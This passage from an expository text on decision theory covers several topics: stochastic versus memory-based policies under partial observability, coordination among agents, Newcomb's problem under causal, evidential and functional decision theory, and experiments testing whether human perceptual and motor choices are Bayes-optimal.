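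There may be no policy that is best at every reading. When an agent can see the state, at least one policy gives the highest possible value in every state. Singh and colleagues show that there can be no such policy when the agent sees only readings. In their example, the agent has a real choice at only one of three readings, and making one action more likely there raises the value of one reading but lowers the value of another. To compare policies, the agent needs a single measure of the whole policy, such as the average payoff per step.

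*Experimental Results on Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies*, by Williams and Singh, uses that measure to test a method that gradually adjusts the action probabilities. One test has three servers, each fastest at one of three types of job. The agent sees the type of each arriving job but not how busy the servers are. The best fixed policy sends each job to its specialist. It places 87% of jobs and drops the rest because the queue is full. The learned policy places 95%. It sends about a quarter of the jobs of the most common type to the server that specialises in the rarest type, which relieves the busiest queue. In another test, an agent moves through a small grid with very limited senses. The learned random policy earns 0.047 per step, compared with 0.024 for the best fixed policy and 0.12 for a method that uses memory.

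Memory is therefore often the better remedy, and a little may be enough. In the example with two identical-looking states, an agent that remembers its last action can alternate between A and B and make at most one mistake. Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling, in *Learning Policies with External Memory*, give the agent some bits that it can set, clear and read along with its sense data. They describe a cart that has to go back and forth between a loading point and an unloading point but can't detect whether it is loaded. The cart needs only one bit, which it sets when it unloads and clears when it reaches the loading point. While the bit is set, it drives towards the loading point. Similarly, a driver who could leave a note on the dashboard after the first intersection would always get home and receive 4, but Piccione and Rubinstein's problem rules out such aids.

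The agent can change a memory bit as a separate action, which uses a step, or as part of any ordinary action, which multiplies the number of actions by 2ᴸ for L bits. The alternative is to search for the best policy without memory, but Peshkin and colleagues cite Michael Littman's proof that this is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it in polynomial time for every problem.

### Several agents with one aim

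Two animals with the same goal can do worse when each follows the rule that is best for an animal alone. Suppose they graze side by side and hear the same source with independent errors. If either one runs, both run, and they receive the same payoff. An animal on its own does best to flee when the rustle is loud, which gives an average payoff of 5.5. But if both follow this rule, they flee from 96% of predators and 36% of wind rustles, and each averages only 4.62. They would return to an average of 5.5 if one of them ignored what it heard. If they could pool their readings and flee only when both heard a loud rustle, they would average 6.38.

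In this case, the animals could improve by adjusting to each other. If one flees from loud rustles, the other's best response is never to start a flight. But this method can also stop short of the best joint outcome. Suppose two agents each choose A or B without communicating. Both receive 2 if they both choose B, 1 if they both choose A, and 0 otherwise. If both choose A, they get half of what they could, but either one would reduce the payoff from 1 to 0 by switching alone. An agent should switch to B only if it thinks the other will choose B with probability above 1/3.

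A single forgetful agent can get stuck in the same way. *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games* (2016) gives an example in which no reading comes up twice in one run. One plan takes a best action at every decision point and is worth 2, but the best plan is worth almost 2.5.

The remedy is to choose all the tables together beforehand. Piccione and Rubinstein, following Isbell, interpret an organisation as a single forgetful decision maker that gives each of its members instructions before they act. The agents in the example could agree on B. But the comparison with the driver has limits. Two drivers, either of whom might reach an intersection first, could agree that one will always exit and the other always continue. They would average 2, which the absent-minded driver can't do because one person can't follow different instructions at intersections that look the same.

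*Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) compares how hard it is to find the two kinds of plan. Deciding whether any plan reaches a given value is NP-complete, even approximately. An algorithm can find a plan that no change at a single decision point would improve in polynomial time, if the number of actions at each point is fixed and a moderate error is acceptable. A team that solves only the easier problem may end up with A.

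Communication can make the problem easier without conveying everything an agent knows. Piccione and Rubinstein give the example of an officer who can see the battlefield but can't describe the enemy's position to the artillery. A message about whether to fire may be enough.

### Readings that depend on the decision function

The proof uses the same sensor model for every decision function. This is wrong if predators learn from the animal's habits, for example if they are loud 80% of the time when the animal ignores loud rustles but only 30% of the time when it flees from them.

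When the animal always stays, it averages 4.5, but fleeing scores higher than staying at a loud rustle. An animal that chooses the best action at each reading therefore starts to flee from loud rustles. The predators then become quieter, and the animal's average falls to 3.75. Most loud rustles now come from the wind, so the score for staying at a loud rustle rises to 0.45, while fleeing scores −0.3. The animal goes back to staying, the predators become loud again, and the cycle repeats.

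To break the cycle, the animal has to compare whole tables, using for each one the readings that it would bring about:

V(d) = Σ P(s) P(o|s,d) q(s,d(o))

By this measure, "always stay" is the best of the four tables. But the animal may find it hard to follow, because when it hears a loud rustle, fleeing is still better on that occasion, and one lapse will teach the predators very little.

### Actions that are evidence about the hidden state

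Here the animal's habits cause the change in the predators. The harder cases are those in which an action is correlated with the hidden state but has no effect on it. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, show that two theories of choice then weight the hidden states differently. With a reading o included, they give an action these values:

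- causal decision theory: Σₛ P(s|o) q(s,a)
- evidential decision theory: Σₛ P(s|o,a) q(s,a)

For the animal, the two are the same, because its choice adds no evidence about what made the rustle.

They differ in Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick first published in 1969. This is the earlier case of the predictor and the closed box, except that the agent can't look inside. The agent takes either the opaque box alone or both it and the transparent box, which holds $1,000. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the agent to take it alone, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the evidential values are $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. A causal decision theorist uses the same probability p that the opaque box is full for both actions, so taking one box is worth $1,000,000 × p and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever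 p is.

Taking one box has a higher evidential value than taking both whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. Everitt and colleagues therefore think that problems with this structure are fairly common, for example when employers predict whether employees will be trustworthy. They also cite a 2009 survey in which 31.4% of philosophers favoured taking both boxes and 21.3% favoured taking one.

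Other cases seem to favour causal decision theory. Everitt and colleagues imagine a parasite that makes people fond of cats and has unpleasant side effects. Suppose 60% of people who pet a kitten have the parasite, compared with 20% of those who don't, and that petting adds 1 to the total value while the parasite subtracts 10. Evidential decision theory gives petting a value of 1 − 6 = −5 and not petting a value of −2, so it favours not petting. But petting doesn't cause the parasite, so causal decision theory values petting 1 higher than not petting. Some evidential theorists answer that an agent who already feels the urge to pet the kitten learns nothing more from doing it. In effect, the urge is a reading, and once the agent has taken it into account, the two formulas agree. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, point out that evidential theories with this defence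 also recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

When there are several decisions, evidential decision theory splits into two versions, one that treats only the next action as evidence and one that treats the whole policy as evidence. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, the agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it before the agent might meet a kitten. An agent using the first version sees the doctor. Under the second, the agent's plan not to pet kittens is already evidence that it is healthy, so it doesn't go. Causal decision theory has only one version because it never treats future actions as evidence about the present state.

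### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

Now suppose that both boxes are transparent. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares take from Gary Drescher, the predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B if and only if it predicts that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would leave the $1,000 in box A. If B is empty, the agent may as well take the $1,000, so there are two decision functions to compare. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, their values are:

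| Decision function | Chance that B is full | Payoff if B is full | Payoff if B is empty | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the $1,000 if B is full | 0.99 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $990,010 |
| Always take both | 0.01 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $11,000 |

Taking both is no worse at either reading and is $1,000 better if B is full. But a table that takes both at every reading is worth about $979,000 less, because the table affects which reading the agent is likely to get.

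The case for choosing after the reading is that the agent can already see the million, and taking the $1,000 as well won't make the million disappear. Evidential decision theory agrees with causal decision theory here, because once the agent has seen that B is full, its choice provides no further evidence about what is in the box.

Defenders of this view know that their opponents usually end up richer. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis replies that people who take both boxes in the opaque version never had a choice about whether to have a million, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". On this view, the predictor rewards a disposition to choose badly, which doesn't make the choice good.

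Lewis concedes, however, that this reply won't persuade an evidential theorist. Suppose the predictor announced that it would leave a million for anyone it predicted would choose irrationally by evidential standards. That choice would then be good evidence of a million, and therefore rational by the same standards, which is a contradiction. An evidential theorist can't accept that a predictor might predictably reward irrationality, so Lewis calls the dispute a standoff.

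Yudkowsky and Soares argue for choosing the whole policy beforehand, mainly because B is nearly always full for agents who leave the $1,000 and empty for those who take it. An agent that knew the problem was coming would want to commit itself to leaving the $1,000, and they think that if a commitment is rational, so is acting as if one had made it. They also point out that an evidential agent would pay for a blindfold, whereas an agent that follows the best policy never expects to lose by seeing more.

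Yudkowsky and Soares support this with an example from Derek Parfit. A driver who is very good at detecting lies finds someone dying in the desert and offers a ride to the city for $1,000 on arrival. The driver will help only if the traveller is going to pay. A traveller who chooses after the reading would have nothing to gain by paying once in the city, and so never gets the ride. Many people think the traveller should pay but that an agent facing two full boxes should take both, although the two problems have the same structure. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that these intuitions are unreliable. But the example could also be used against their view, since the duty to repay someone who saved your life may explain why paying seems right.

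A causal decision theorist can accept the argument about commitment and still make the same final choice. Everitt and colleagues describe a contract, for the opaque version, that costs $300,000 and makes the agent pay $2,000 if it takes both boxes. A causal agent will sign before the prediction but not afterwards. Signing beforehand causes the predictor to expect one box and leaves the agent with $700,000. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) likewise distinguishes the policy an agent would have wanted to commit to from the action causal decision theory recommends once the agent faces the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares report that some causal decision theorists, including James Joyce, accept this change over time as rational, but they object to a theory that advises agents to stop using it as soon as they can.

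Their alternative, functional decision theory, treats the decision as the output of a mathematical function that the predictor may also be working out. If the function had given a different output, the prediction would have been different too, just as two calculators doing the same sum give the same answer without affecting each other. The parasite doesn't work out anybody's decision, so a functional decision theorist pets the kitten. The theories compare as follows:

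| Problem | Causal | Evidential | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb, opaque box | Take both | Take one | Take one |
| Newcomb, transparent boxes, B full | Take both | Take both | Take one |
| Kitten and parasite | Pet | Don't pet | Pet |

Neal (2026) argues in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that the answer to the opaque version depends on how the predictor works. A realistic predictor would use statistical patterns, such as how people with a similar background have chosen, and would be right only somewhat more often than chance. The agent's deliberation comes later and can't influence those patterns, so the agent should take both boxes. On Neal's account, a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the agent's thoughts. If the simulation is conscious, the agent can't tell whether it is the real participant or the simulated one. If the agent has even a 50% chance of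 being the simulation, taking one box has a good chance of causing the million to be there, so causal decision theory also recommends taking one box.

The same reasoning seems to apply to transparent boxes, since a simulated agent could also see a full box B. The reasoning works only if the agent cares about the money that the real participant will receive, and it doesn't help with a predictor that uses only statistics. Functional decision theory also has difficulty with such a predictor, because it must determine whether the prediction depends on the agent's decision function, like the second calculator, or is merely correlated with it, like the parasite. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the agent already has a graph of these dependencies, and they describe working out such a graph from observation and experiment as perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

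## Do people choose this way, and what do their choices reveal?

To test whether people follow the optimal rule, an experimenter decides how often each hidden state occurs, sets the payoffs in points or money, and measures how noisy a person's senses or movements are. Together these determine the optimal choice, which the experimenter compares with what the person does.

Comparing people's choices with the optimal ones relies on assumptions. *Suboptimality in perceptual decision making* (Rahnev and Denison, 2018) lists the usual ones, including that sensory noise is normally distributed and that people adopt the prior and payoffs the experimenter has set. If someone's choices differ from the optimal ones, either the person is choosing badly or one of these assumptions is false.

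### Pointing near a penalty area

Trommershäuser, Maloney and Landy asked people to reach out quickly and touch a screen showing a green circle partly overlapped by a red one. In a typical version, described in *Dissecting Bayes*, touching the green circle earns 100 points, touching the red one loses 100, and touching the overlap or missing both scores 0. People can see both circles clearly but can't control exactly where a fast movement will end, so the uncertainty is more in the transitions than in the senses.

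The circles each have a radius of 9 mm, their centres are 13.5 mm apart, and the typical standard deviation of the end points is 3.9 mm. The best place to aim is then about 1.7 mm from the centre of the green circle, on the side away from the red one. Aiming there earns about 87 points per reach on average, compared with 84 for aiming at the centre.

People come close to choosing optimally. In a similar task in *Risky visuomotor choices during rapid reaching in childhood*, 15 adults faced two sizes of penalty and two distances between the circles. They aimed further from the penalty circle when the penalty was larger or the circles were closer together, and on average their aim points were statistically indistinguishable from the best ones. *Trading off speed and accuracy in rapid, goal-directed movements* (Dean, Wu and Maloney, 2007) used a target whose value fell steadily to zero, so people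 had to weigh speed against accuracy. Of the 16 subjects, 13 performed indistinguishably from optimal.

But these results don't show that people know how variable their movements are, because someone with inaccurate beliefs can still aim nearly optimally. *Testing Whether Humans Have an Accurate Model of Their Own Motor Uncertainty* points out that such experiments are not very sensitive to that knowledge. With the figures above, aiming half a millimetre away from the best point lowers the average score by only about 0.3 points per reach. *Dissecting Bayes* considers a hypothetical person who distorts probabilities, for example by treating a 5% chance as about 8%. This person's preferred aim point would still be almost optimal.

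### Reaching with blurred feedback

In *Bayesian integration in sensorimotor learning*, Körding and Wolpert (2004) tested whether people combine a prior with sensory evidence. Ten people reached for a target without seeing their hand. A cursor represented the finger, but on each trial the computer shifted it sideways by a random distance, with a mean of 1 cm to the right and a standard deviation of 0.5 cm. Halfway through the movement, the cursor appeared for a tenth of a second as a sharp dot, a medium cloud of dots or a large cloud, or didn't appear at all. Each person made 2,000 reaches, and the analysis used the last 1,000.

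The shift is the hidden state, and the flash is the sense reading. With squared error as the loss, the best estimate of the shift is again the mean of the posterior, which for normal distributions is a weighted average:

best estimate = w × (mean shift) + (1 − w) × (sensed shift), where w = σ²(sensor) / [σ²(sensor) + σ²(prior)]

The noisier the reading, the larger the weight w on the prior. Körding and Wolpert estimated the sensory noise from people's responses, which gives these predictions:

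| Feedback | Sensory noise (standard deviation) | Weight on the prior | Best estimate when the sensed shift is 2 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp dot | 0.36 cm | 0.34 | 1.66 cm |
| Medium cloud | 0.67 cm | 0.64 | 1.36 cm |
| Large cloud | 0.80 cm | 0.72 | 1.28 cm |
| None | – | 1 | 1.00 cm |

People relied more on the average shift as the blur increased. Without feedback, they pointed 0.97 cm to the left of the target, which almost exactly cancelled the average shift. Someone who relied only on the flash would have made the same average correction at every level of blur.

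People might also have learned a habit without representing any probabilities. To detect this, Körding and Wolpert showed them where the cursor had ended up only after trials with the sharp dot. A habit learned from those trials would produce the same correction for the clouds, but people corrected less for the clouds. Another six people were tested with a prior that had two peaks 4 cm apart, and their responses fitted a prior with peaks 4.8 cm apart.

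However, the noise estimates in the table assume people combine the evidence in the Bayesian way. An independent test would need a separate measurement of each person's sensory noise, which Körding and Wolpert say is hard to get. They therefore describe the match with the theory as qualitative.

Duffy, Igan and colleagues (2021), in *On Bayesian integration in sensorimotor learning*, reanalysed the same data trial by trial and concluded that people had not learned the prior. On trials without feedback, people's corrections leaned towards the last shift they had seen, which an ideal learner's corrections would not do once it knew the prior. They found no comparable effect of the average of all the shifts seen so far. This second finding is weak evidence, because the running average hardly changes after hundreds of trials, which makes its effect difficult to measure. The standard error of their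 estimate is about 0.9, almost as large as the effect of 1 expected if people followed the average exactly.

Duffy and colleagues also report that people were more sensitive to the clouds than to the sharp dot, the opposite of the original finding. Their main measure is how strongly the feedback predicts where the cursor would have ended up if the feedback had been accurate. But someone who corrected fully would bring the cursor to the target every time, so a stronger relation could also mean people corrected less. They say their result also holds for the final position of the finger. The bias towards recent trials is the more convincing part of their criticism.

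### Changing base rates and payoffs

In signal detection experiments, people say which of two stimuli they have seen or heard, and their cut point is usually called a criterion. *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* gives the optimal criterion as a function of the prior odds multiplied by a ratio of payoff differences. For the animal in the long grass, that product is the reciprocal of 18/7, its threshold for the likelihood ratio. Tripling the prior odds of a predator should therefore move the cut point by the same amount as tripling the benefit of fleeing when a predator is there.

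People adjust their criteria to priors. In *Prior Information Shapes Perceptual Confidence*, 75 people changed their criteria in response to cues about how probable a signal was, but their ability to detect it did not change. In *Suboptimal but intact integration of Bayesian components during perceptual decision-making in autism*, 77 autistic and non-autistic people sorted tilted patterns into two categories, one of which made up either 25% or 75% of the trials. Their criteria differed more between the two conditions when the patterns had lower contrast. This agrees with the rule, since the prior should move a cut point further when the sensor is noisier. Overall, autistic and non-autistic people shifted their criteria by similar amounts.

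But according to Rahnev and Denison, most studies find that people shift too little for unequal base rates, and usually even less for unequal payoffs. *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude* compared the two directly, using conditions with the same optimal shift. People shifted less in response to rewards than to probability cues.

Rahnev and Denison discuss several explanations. People may find it hard to locate the best cut point because the average payoff changes so little near it. For example, if the animal moved its cut point for loudness only halfway from the neutral value of 1 to the best value of 1.47, its expected value would be 6.25 instead of 6.32. People may also be unsure of the base rate and assume that it is close to 50%. Neither explanation accounts for why errors are larger with payoffs than with base rates. But people who value being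 right as well as earning money will resist giving the better-paying answer when they think it is probably wrong. They may then be following the optimal rule with payoffs that differ from the experimenter's.

Other failures are harder to explain this way. Rahnev and Denison reanalysed an experiment in which 17 people judged the tilt of a pattern in four sessions each. Both tilts were equally common, but people significantly favoured one answer in 57 of the 68 sessions. The biases were fairly stable within each person, so a group can look unbiased on average even when most of its members are biased. People also let their last answer influence the next one even when the trials are unrelated. When people are paid to give as many correct answers as possible in a fixed time, they usually take too long over each one. But even trained doctors and airport screeners stop too early in visual searches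 where misses are dangerous, and miss too many targets.

Near-optimal results seem to be less common in more complex tasks. Most experiments offer only two answers, but *The suboptimality of perceptual decision making with multiple alternatives* (Yeon and Rahnev, 2020) reports four experiments that offered more. In all four, most of the sensory information was lost before the decision. Conscious judgement is even further from optimal. Maloney calls Bayesian decision theory "fundamentally wrong" as a model of it, because people's errors with probabilities are large and systematic. *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference* gives the example of people who guess a stranger's occupation from a description and ignore how common each occupation is.

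Rahnev and Denison recommend that researchers stop asking whether behaviour is optimal and instead build detailed models of how people decide. Recent work is moving in this direction. In *Stimulus uncertainty and relative reward rates determine adaptive responding in perceptual decision-making*, de la Cuesta-Ferrer, Koß and colleagues (2025) question the assumption that observers use a fixed criterion, citing growing evidence that they keep adjusting it to the demands of the task. Ostwald and colleagues treat each decision rule as a hypothesis about what people do and judge it by how well it fits their choices, whether or not it is optimal. They also allow for people deciding on one answer but giving another by mistake.

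### Why choices don't separate beliefs from payoffs

If someone's criterion differs from the optimal one, their prior may be wrong or they may care about something other than the experimenter's payoffs. We often can't tell which from their choices alone.

The first row below gives the animal's own prior and stakes, and the other two rows produce the same threshold:

| Prior for a predator | Saved by fleeing from a predator | Given up by fleeing from wind | Flee when the likelihood ratio exceeds |
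|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 35 | 10 | 18/7 |
| 0.28 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 18/7 |
| 0.50 | 7 | 18 | 18/7 |

The animal in the first row thinks predators are rare but missing one is very bad. The animal in the second row thinks predators are more common and the two mistakes are equally bad. Both have a cut point of 1.47, so they choose the same action at every loudness. Giving them better or worse ears wouldn't help us tell them apart, because the likelihood-ratio threshold doesn't depend on the sensor.

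The same ambiguity exists for any number of states and actions. The prior and the state-action value enter each score only through the product P(s) q(s,a), so we can multiply P(s) by any positive number k(s) and divide q(s,a) by k(s) without changing any score. The new weights may not add up to 1, but rescaling them multiplies every score by the same factor, which leaves the choice unchanged. The second row of the table follows from the first with k = 2.8 for a predator and k = 0.8 for wind.

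Daunizeau, den Ouden and colleagues note in *Observing the Observer (I)* (2010) that, by the complete class theorem, any admissible rule is optimal for some combination of beliefs and losses, but that combination is never unique. Ostwald and colleagues add that, with enough freedom in choosing the costs, any policy can be made optimal, and that doing so need not explain anything. Even an observer who knew the agent's beliefs could not fully recover its payoffs because, as Körding and Wolpert note in *Bayesian decision theory in sensorimotor control* (2006), multiplying every payoff by the same positive constant leaves all decisions unchanged.

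The two animals would behave differently if we could change the stakes. Suppose each receives the same reward for correctly guessing the cause of a rustle, with nothing else at stake. The first should guess "predator" only when the likelihood ratio exceeds 9, which puts its cut point at 2.10. The second should keep its cut point at 1.47. This test works only if the new reward replaces the animals' own payoffs, which may not happen, since some people value being right in addition to the reward.

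### Inferring beliefs and payoffs together

Inverse decision-making works back from a person's choices to the beliefs and payoffs that would make those choices optimal. Many combinations fit, so the researcher has to add assumptions or data. Daunizeau and colleagues put a prior on the unknown quantities, based on what the researcher already knows about the task. The prior helps pick out one solution, but if two explanations fit the choices equally well, the answer depends on the prior. Observing people in several conditions should also help because, as argued earlier, many decisions based on different information restrict the payoffs more than one decision does.

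*Inverse Decision-Making Using Neural Amortized Bayesian Actors* (Straub, Niehues and colleagues, 2024) studies tasks with a continuous response, such as throwing at a target. Someone who regularly throws short may believe that targets tend to be close, or may think that overshooting is worse than undershooting. Comparing such explanations requires computing the optimal action for many combinations of beliefs and error penalties, which is usually slow. Straub and colleagues train a neural network to approximate the optimal action for any combination within a chosen family. Training takes about ten minutes, after which the network can be used to estimate one person's beliefs and the penalties they assign to errors from 60 trials in about ten seconds.

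The researchers first tested the method on simulated people whose beliefs and costs they knew. For a squared-error cost, the best action has an exact formula, and the network recovered the true values as accurately as the formula did. When the cost treated overshooting and undershooting differently, a change in the estimated prior could offset a change in the estimated cost. Fixing either one at its true value let the researchers estimate the other more accurately.

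Another remedy is to vary the sensory noise. The prior affects the posterior more when the evidence is poor, whereas the costs don't affect the posterior. Straub and colleagues simulated 45 trials at each of two noise levels, with a cost for effort, and could estimate both the prior and the cost well. With all 90 trials at one noise level, the estimates were less certain, and the effects of the prior and the cost were harder to separate.

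Varying the noise works here but not for the two animals because Straub and colleagues assume that the cost of a response follows the same formula for every target. Multiplying the cost by a different number for each target, as k(s) does, would usually break that formula, so the assumption rules out many of the rival explanations. The reliability of the estimates therefore depends on the assumption.

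Straub and colleagues show mixed results for real people, using one person from each of three experiments. For someone throwing bean bags at targets 0.9 to 3.4 metres away, the estimated prior was centred close to the true average distance, and the data slightly favoured a cost that differed between overshooting and undershooting. For someone sliding a virtual puck, the researchers could not tell from the data which of the seven forms of cost applied, and the prior was very uncertain. For someone producing a required amount of force, the estimated prior depended heavily on which form of cost the researchers assumed. The method recovers beliefs and costs well when its model is correct, as in the simulations, but with real people it is often unclear which model is correct.

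### Does acting well require an accurate picture of the world?

An agent can choose well without perceiving the world accurately in every respect. Maloney considers perceptual accuracy secondary, if it matters at all. The importance of an error in judging distance, for example, depends on whether someone is jumping over a chasm or throwing a stone.

The psychologist Donald Hoffman compares perception to the icons on a computer screen, which help people use the machine without showing its circuits. According to his interface theory of perception, natural selection favours senses that track payoffs, and these senses generally do not show the world as it is.

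For example, suppose pools of water have four equally common levels of salt, 1 to 4. An animal needs a moderate amount, so levels 2 and 3 are worth 10 and levels 1 and 4 are worth nothing. It chooses between two random pools, and its senses can give only two different signals. If one signal means low salt (1 or 2) and the other means high salt (3 or 4), each covers one good level and one bad one, so the animal averages 5 whichever pool it chooses. If instead one signal means a middle level and the other means an extreme, the animal can't tell the least salty water from the most salty, but it finds a good pool whenever there is one and averages 7.5.

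Marlene Berke and others replied in 2022 that this argument depends on the animal having a fixed goal. They use evolutionary simulations to argue that selection favours accurate representation when an animal has many changing goals but its perception stays the same. Suppose the animal in the example needs a lot of salt on half of all days, and on those days levels 3 and 4 are worth 10 and the others nothing. The sense that separates the middle from the extremes is useless on those days. Over all days, either two-signal sense averages 6.25, while a sense that distinguishes all four levels averages 7.5. This applies the earlier point, that an agent facing many payoff tables needs the whole posterior, to the evolution of the senses.

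The reply holds only if perception cannot adapt. If hunger or thirst could change which levels looked alike, two signals would be enough to get 7.5 on both kinds of day. Finer senses may also use more energy, and in this example they are worth having only if that energy is worth less than 1.25 per choice.

An animal that distinguishes all four levels needn't perceive them in their true order. If it perceived them as unrelated colours, it could learn which colour to choose for each goal and do equally well. Changing goals therefore favour senses that preserve differences in the world, but this alone doesn't show that perception resembles the world. A true ordering would help with a new goal if the value of water rose or fell steadily with its salt. After trying levels 1 and 2, the animal could guess whether level 4 was worth trying, whereas with unrelated colours it would have to taste water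 at every level.
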